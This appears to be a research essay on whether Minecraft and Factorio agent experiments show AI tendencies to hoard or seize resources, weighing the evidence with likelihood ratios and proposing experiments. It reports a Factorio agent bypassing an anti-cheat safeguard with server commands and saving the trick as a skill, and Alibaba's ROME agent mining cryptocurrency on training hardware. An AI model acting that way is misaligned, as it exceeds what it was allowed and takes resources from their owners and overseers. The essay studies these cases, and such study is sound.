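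According to the *Factorio Learning Environment* website, by September 2025 newer models had succeeded for the first time at tasks in the harder half of lab-play, often without fully automating production. Agents carried materials by hand and stored them in chests, and this stock could keep a production line running through the 60-second check. So a short test doesn't always discourage stockpiling. Here a small reserve could replace a working factory because the check was so short, but it wouldn't have been enough for an hour-long check.

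When a task requires machines, building them is easy to mistake for a choice to invest. *Factoriax* (2026), a fast simulator modeled on Factorio, includes a task with a limit of 2,000 game ticks, which is too short for an agent to assemble the product by hand. The agent has to build a production line, just as a Minecraft agent has to make a stone pickaxe to get iron. With a looser deadline, the line would be optional, and building one would be better evidence that the agent tends to invest in tools.

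*Prime Agent* (2026) reports a much longer run, using a system that lets a language model delegate work to copies of itself and save useful skills. With this system, Claude Sonnet 5 played Factorio for seven days and completed 24 of the game's 196 technologies, with no sign of stalling. At one point it accidentally reset the world, which cut its total from five technologies to one, but it kept playing.

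In another Factorio run, the agent found server commands that put resources directly into its machines. It used them despite a safeguard against cheating, then saved the method as a skill for later. This is closer to the behavior that worries Omohundro than crafting a pickaxe is, since the agent bypassed the rules to get materials and kept the means of getting more. But the system encourages saving skills, and the task was again to build a bigger factory. One run also can't show how common this behavior is.

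### Which absences count

Short episodes lead Minecraft agents to invest less and gather less surplus than long-running agents would. An agent that makes no spare tools in a ten-minute game may not have time to benefit from them, and one trained with a 17-second horizon has little incentive to make them. Neither case is good evidence about an agent that expects to operate for years. The difference between short and long episodes is probably largest for money and machines, which can compound, and smallest for materials like wood, which are easy to replace and don't increase in storage.

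The gap is also wider for agents with open-ended goals than for an agent whose goal is one iron pickaxe, because the open-ended agents could use the extra hours to build farms and mines.

If an agent filled a chest with wood two minutes before the end of an episode, habit would be a more likely explanation than foresight, because the agent would never get to use the wood. Habit would be especially plausible if the agent had been trained on videos of people who expected to come back to the same world the next day.

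## How far Minecraft results should move belief in real-world convergence

People who argue about convergent resource acquisition often mean different things. The weak claim is that the real economy has hub resources, such as energy and money, that are worth gathering for most goals. The strong claim is that capable trained agents in the real world will gather surplus resources and take them from others.

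A person can accept the weak form and doubt the strong one. Thorstad, for example, grants that money would serve many goals but doubts the arguments that AI systems will disempower people to get it. The strong form could also be true for reasons that have little to do with the weak one. If developers rewarded their systems for revenue, those systems might accumulate money whether or not it served their other goals.

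Minecraft provides almost no evidence for the weak form, because the weak form is about how the real economy works. The physics of energy and the tables of what industries buy from one another are much better evidence. The game could be more informative about the strong form, since some of the language models that play Minecraft also do real work. How informative it is depends on what the agents do in the game.

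### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule for updating a belief is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A belief of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1. The probabilities in the examples below are guesses, chosen to show how the reasoning works.

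Suppose an agent that has to make an iron tool gathers iron. If the strong form is true, the probability of this is perhaps 0.98. If the strong form is false, it is still perhaps 0.97, because the agent can't make the tool any other way. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, which raises a belief of 50 percent to about 50.3 percent.

Now suppose researchers shuffle the recipes before each game, so the agent can't rely on guides or videos. They ask it to be on a certain hilltop at noon the next day, which requires no materials, and on the way it fills a chest with stone and ore. The probability of this might be 0.6 if the strong form is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio is 3, which would raise a belief of 50 percent to 75 percent. The second probability is above 0 because the agent might collect materials out of habit or by accident, and the first is below 1 because an agent that would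 hoard money or computing power might see no use for blocks.

If a full chest would support the strong form, an empty one must count against it. Under the same guesses, an empty chest has a probability of 0.4 if the strong form is true and 0.8 if it is false, so finding one would lower belief in the strong form from 50 percent to 33 percent.

Seeing more agents gather iron for iron tools adds little evidence of real-world convergence. They all play by the same recipes, and many learned from the same videos and guides, so after the first few, another agent gathering iron is practically certain whether or not real-world convergence holds. Counting 100 such agents as independent evidence would wrongly raise belief from 50 percent to 74 percent.

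### When a model is a good guide to its target

These calculations assume that an agent's behavior in the game indicates what it or similar agents would do elsewhere. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) uses the standard distinction between internal validity, where an experiment reveals something about the particular system in the laboratory, and external validity, where it also reveals something about the wider class of systems the experimenters care about. A careful count of the wood logs an agent collects could be internally valid and still provide no evidence about whether agents would acquire data centers.

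Counting the similarities between Minecraft and the real world isn't a reliable way to judge the analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of swans and line segments. "Has the same color as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "is congruent with" does for line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

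The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions for a good analogy. First, in the system we know, the features the two systems share must be clearly connected to the feature we want to infer. Second, there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the other system. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that the drug meperidine made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. Morphine was a useful comparison because it was known to have both effects.

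The argument from tree chopping to the strong form fails Bartha's first condition. Minecraft agents collect what their tasks require, but nobody has shown that this leads them to collect a surplus or take resources from others. Without that evidence, we can't use them as an analogy to infer that real-world agents will go from gathering to hoarding.

But differences between the game and the world don't always weaken the analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and although that made it less like Antarctica, the lakes support the idea of life on Mars then more strongly than now, because cold makes life harder. Similarly, abundant wood and short episodes make hoarding less worthwhile in Minecraft. If a capable agent hoarded there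 on purpose anyway, these differences would make hoarding elsewhere more likely.

### The dispute over artificial black holes

Physicists have a similar problem with black holes. Stephen Hawking predicted that they give off radiation, but it is too faint for astronomers to detect. In 1981, William Unruh proposed looking for a similar effect in fluids. Where a fluid flows faster than sound, sound can't travel back upstream, much as light can't escape from a black hole. In 2016, Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the equivalent of Hawking's radiation in an ultracold gas.

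Philosophers disagree about whether this is evidence that real black holes radiate. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, argue that it can be. The models of both systems rest on the same assumption, that the effect doesn't depend on the small-scale details of what the system is made of. Evidence for the effect in the gas makes that assumption more probable, which raises the probability that black holes radiate.

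Crowther and colleagues reply that this argument is circular. The experiment can support the claim that anything correctly described by the standard model of black holes would radiate, but it can't show that the model correctly describes real black holes, which nobody has independently confirmed.

A Minecraft experiment can show how a certain kind of agent behaves when resources, rewards and owners are arranged in a certain way, but not whether the real world has that arrangement. Researchers can investigate that directly by measuring what industries buy and watching today's AI systems at work. Applying the results to future AI systems is harder to justify, because those systems might be much more capable than today's and have different goals, and nobody can check yet whether a model of them is right.

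The argument that analogue experiments can be evidence also limits what Minecraft can show. Dardashti and colleagues prove that, under plausible starting assumptions, the support from additional experiments levels off, however many different kinds of system researchers use. The hilltop example can illustrate this. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that current training methods give agents a general tendency to gather more than they need. The strong form has an 80 percent chance of being true if they do and a 20 percent chance if they don't. An agent with the tendency fills the chest 11 times in 15, and one without it fills the chest once in 15.

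These figures produce the earlier probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, so one full chest again moves belief in the strong form from 50% to 75%. A second, independent full chest moves it only to 79.5%, and no number of chests can move it past 80%. By then the experiments have almost proved that the tendency exists, and the remaining doubt is about whether it carries over to the real world.

Dardashti and colleagues also prove that experimenters learn less about the target from a laboratory system whose physics they already understand well. This applies to the iron tool, since anyone who has read the recipe already knows what the agent will collect.

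### Checking the steps instead of the whole

Researchers need to know something about the target to judge whether a model is a good guide to it, but if they know enough to be sure, they may not need the model. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott argues in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many difficulties in language model research are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

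*Models and mechanisms*, a paper about using animals to learn about people, proposes a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps that produce an effect in the animal, then study in people only the steps that are most likely to differ.

For an agent to gather surplus or take things as the theory predicts, several things have to happen:

1. Resources help with the agent's goal.
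2. The agent can work out that they help and can get them.
3. Having more than the goal requires would help further.
4. The agent notices this and acts on it.
5. If the extra belongs to someone else, nothing the agent cares about stops it from taking it.

Minecraft experiments have shown the first two steps many times. The third is mostly false in the game, because a fifth log does little for an agent making an iron pickaxe, but it is often true of money and computing power in the real world. The fourth and fifth steps depend more on the agent than on its surroundings. A game could be most useful for studying these two steps, which researchers have studied least.

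### Why a failure to gather is weak evidence

An agent that never builds up a reserve might lack either the tendency or the ability to do so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to attempt). The strong form is about the propensities of capable agents, so an agent that can't open a chest doesn't test it.

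Suppose only half of the agents in the hilltop experiment have the skill to fill a chest. The probability of a full chest falls from 0.6 to 0.3 if the strong form is true, and from 0.2 to 0.1 if it is false. The ratio is still 3, so a full chest is as informative as before. But the probability of an empty chest rises to 0.7 if the strong form is true and to 0.9 if it is false, so an empty chest lowers belief only from 50 percent to 44 percent. If only one agent in ten has the skill, an empty chest lowers it to 49 percent.

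This is why the Algoverse agent that gathered blocks and starved is such weak evidence against convergence on survival. Researchers can address this by directly asking the agent, in a separate game, to do the task in question. If it can fill a chest when asked, its failure to fill one on the way to the hilltop is stronger evidence against convergence.

The opposite mistake is to see purpose in clumsy behavior. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded all the signing by another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

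Summerfield and colleagues argue that perfect behavior is the wrong baseline for an AI system, since any system makes some random errors. Zero extra logs is likewise the wrong baseline for surplus gathering, because a player who fells a whole tree for one log will have several left over. The baseline should be the number of extra blocks the agent picks up when they are useless, which an experimenter needs to compare with the number it picks up when they could help.

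### Three ways to read the evidence so far

The best argument for raising belief in the strong form is that capable agents take useful steps that nobody rewards. In the dragon task of Xie and colleagues, language models passed dozens of checkpoints toward a goal that takes hours to reach. If agents could never do this, the strong form would probably be false, so their success removes one reason to doubt it. Ji and colleagues' agents even gathered resources before they had a task, although the researchers' measure gave higher scores to full inventories. Defenders of the strong form can add that a solo game removes most reasons to hoard, so the lack of hoarding there doesn't show that agents wouldn't hoard elsewhere.

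Suppose the probability that agents succeed at long chains of unrewarded steps is 0.95 if the strong form is true and 0.85 if it is false. Seeing them succeed would then raise belief in the strong form from 50 percent to 53 percent.

The best case for lowering belief in real-world convergence is that Minecraft agents have had free materials, few restrictions and plenty of storage space. If they readily hoarded, someone should have noticed. None of the experiments discussed so far clearly shows a capable agent that knew the recipes building up a large reserve without a reward or a programmed rule for doing so. VPT mostly ignored extra logs even though its developers rewarded it for collecting them.

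The lack of clear cases of stockpiling is weaker evidence than it would be if researchers had routinely measured it. They usually report which items an agent made and how quickly, not how much wood it had left. Many of the agents also had too little time or too short a horizon to benefit from a reserve. The lack of clear cases might have a probability of 0.8 if the strong form is true and 0.9 if it is false, which would lower belief in the strong form from 50 percent to 47 percent.

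The case for leaving belief unchanged is stronger than the case for raising or lowering it. The recipes explain nearly all of the gathering, and the rest is weak evidence in both directions. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the iron tool, the long chains and the lack of clear hoarding gives 1.004, which moves a belief of 50 percent to 50.1 percent. These ratios are guesses, and others would give different answers. But to move far from 50 percent, someone would have to argue that one of these results is much more likely on one view than on the other, and it's hard to see which one.

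### Evidence from language models

Some researchers test for instrumental convergence without a game, by describing a situation to a language model and reading its plan. InstrumentalEval has 76 such tasks in six categories: avoiding being switched off, breaking into computers, self-copying, concealing bad behavior, pretending to share people's aims, and deception more broadly. None is specifically about gathering resources.

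*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these tasks to study how training changes a model. It tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released reasoning model, at 16 points in its later training. In that training, the model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization), and finally earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

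Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence. Alparslan and colleagues counted a response as convergent if it scored at least 0.5.

| Stage of training | Convergent responses out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference optimization | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
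| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The share rose early in training, then fell to less than half of its starting level. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks stopped producing convergent responses and three started. If each of those 16 changes were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2 percent of the time. Alparslan and colleagues also tested the scores, and they report p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the body of the paper. The fall is probably real whichever pair is correct.

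The rise is less certain, because when a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of them at the peak, compared with 88 percent for the final model. Part of the fall could also come from the test's length limit. Alparslan and colleagues cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and reasoning models often write more than that before they answer. If the model reasoned for longer late in training, fewer of its responses may have contained a finished plan.

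They checked whether the wording of the tasks could explain the pattern. Some tasks practically invite a bad answer, such as one that asks an AI system organizing a climate conference how it would handle skeptics, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice." Wording explained about 15 percent of the variation in scores, and removing one simple measure of harmful framing did not change the fall. Even so, a model that describes secret steps when asked for them may only be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues say many studies of scheming fail to rule out this explanation.

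A larger model in the same family, with 32 billion parameters, went from 27 convergent responses after supervised fine-tuning to 17 at the end. It produced more of them than the smaller model at both stages. This is consistent with convergence increasing with ability, but two models are too few to show a trend.

The study is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to these behaviors. It is weaker evidence against the strong form, because solving math problems gives a model little reason to gather anything. Alparslan and colleagues make the same point about their result. A fall like this might have a probability of 0.3 if the strong form is true and 0.4 if it is false, which would lower belief in the strong form from 50 percent to 43 percent. The Minecraft results justify a smaller change in either direction, even though the model in this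 study only wrote about what it would do.

At least one case also involves an agent acting on real equipment. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba's ROME agent used some of its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, although its task instructions didn't include this and its tasks didn't require it.

This is much closer to the strong form than tree chopping, because the computing power belonged to somebody who wanted it for something else. But the paper doesn't give a rate, and it doesn't show that the agent sought the money as a means to some other goal. The agent could have been repeating something from its training data. Developers also run many agents, and only the strange incidents become known, so one case can show that this happens but not that it is typical. It should still move belief in the strong form more than any number of Minecraft agents making wooden pickaxes.

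### Four experiments that would tell more

The following experiments would make Minecraft a better test of the strong form. Each uses an agent that has already performed the behavior when asked.

**Randomized recipes.** The rewired game gave every item its own material. Here, researchers would shuffle the recipes before every game, so a boat might take sand in one game and coal in the next. The agent could look up the current recipes in a book, because an agent that doesn't know what it needs has a good reason to collect a bit of everything, as XENON did.

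The researchers would then count what the agent collects beyond the listed amount. In some games, wood would have no use. An agent that chopped as many trees in those games as in the others would be following a habit learned from people. If the agent instead collected the right amount of whatever the new recipe required, that would show it had worked out what it needed, but this result would barely change belief in the strong form.

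The hilltop task is one example of a goal that needs no materials, and it needs two versions to be a fair test. In the first, hostile creatures appear at night, so armor and walls would improve the agent's chances, although it could succeed without them. In the second, there are no creatures and the agent doesn't get hungry, so materials are useless. Instrumental convergence predicts that the agent will gather more in the dangerous version, but an agent gathering out of habit would gather about the same amount in both. If the agent fills a chest in the safe version, that is a reason to doubt that it filled one in the dangerous version for instrumental reasons.

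In one possible experiment, an agent needs 10 iron ingots, and a neighbor's chest contains 20. A sign gives the owner's name, and the agent's instructions don't mention the chest. The agent could mine the iron instead, and the researchers would vary how long that takes, from one minute to an hour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem predicts that an agent with limited concern for the owner will take the iron from the chest once mining takes long enough, so the researchers would look for the mining time at which this happens.

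In some games the sign would instead invite anyone to take the iron, to check that the agent can see and open the chest. In others, the owner would be watching. An agent that took iron only when nobody was there would be more worrying than one that took it either way, since the second might not have understood the sign. Taking all 20 ingots would also suggest surplus gathering. A version closer to Cale's proposal would leave out the sign and test whether the agent could tell from the surroundings that somebody would mind.

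The agent plays long episodes with one goal, such as owning an iron pickaxe when the game ends, and gets no reward for milestones along the way. An agent learning from scratch would probably fail, so the researchers would need one that already plays well and can keep notes.

Researchers could tell some copies of the agent that the game lasts one hour and others that it lasts 100, then compare only the first hour. The copies would have the same abilities, habits and surroundings, so a difference in how much they gathered would have to come from how long they expected the game to last. The researchers could also let the longer games continue after the agent has its pickaxe. With 99 hours left, it could wait, make a spare, or build farms and walls to protect the one it has.

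The table gives illustrative probabilities for each result and the belief that would follow from a starting point of 50 percent.

| Observation | Probability if the strong form is true | Probability if it is false | Belief if observed | Belief if not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects well beyond a known, randomized recipe | 0.7 | 0.4 | 64% | 33% |
| Fills a chest for a goal that needs nothing, with randomized recipes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 33% |
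| Takes from a chest it knows belongs to someone | 0.35 | 0.1 | 78% | 42% |
| Gathers more when it expects a longer game, beyond what the goal requires | 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% | 38% |

Multiplying the four ratios together would be a mistake if the results come from the same model, because one quirk of its training could produce all of them. Testing several models from different developers would help, unless they all learned from the same recordings of people playing. The chest experiment would be a sensible place to start because it needs only an ordinary game, a sign and a neighbor, and is the only one of the four that directly tests whether an agent will take somebody else's property.
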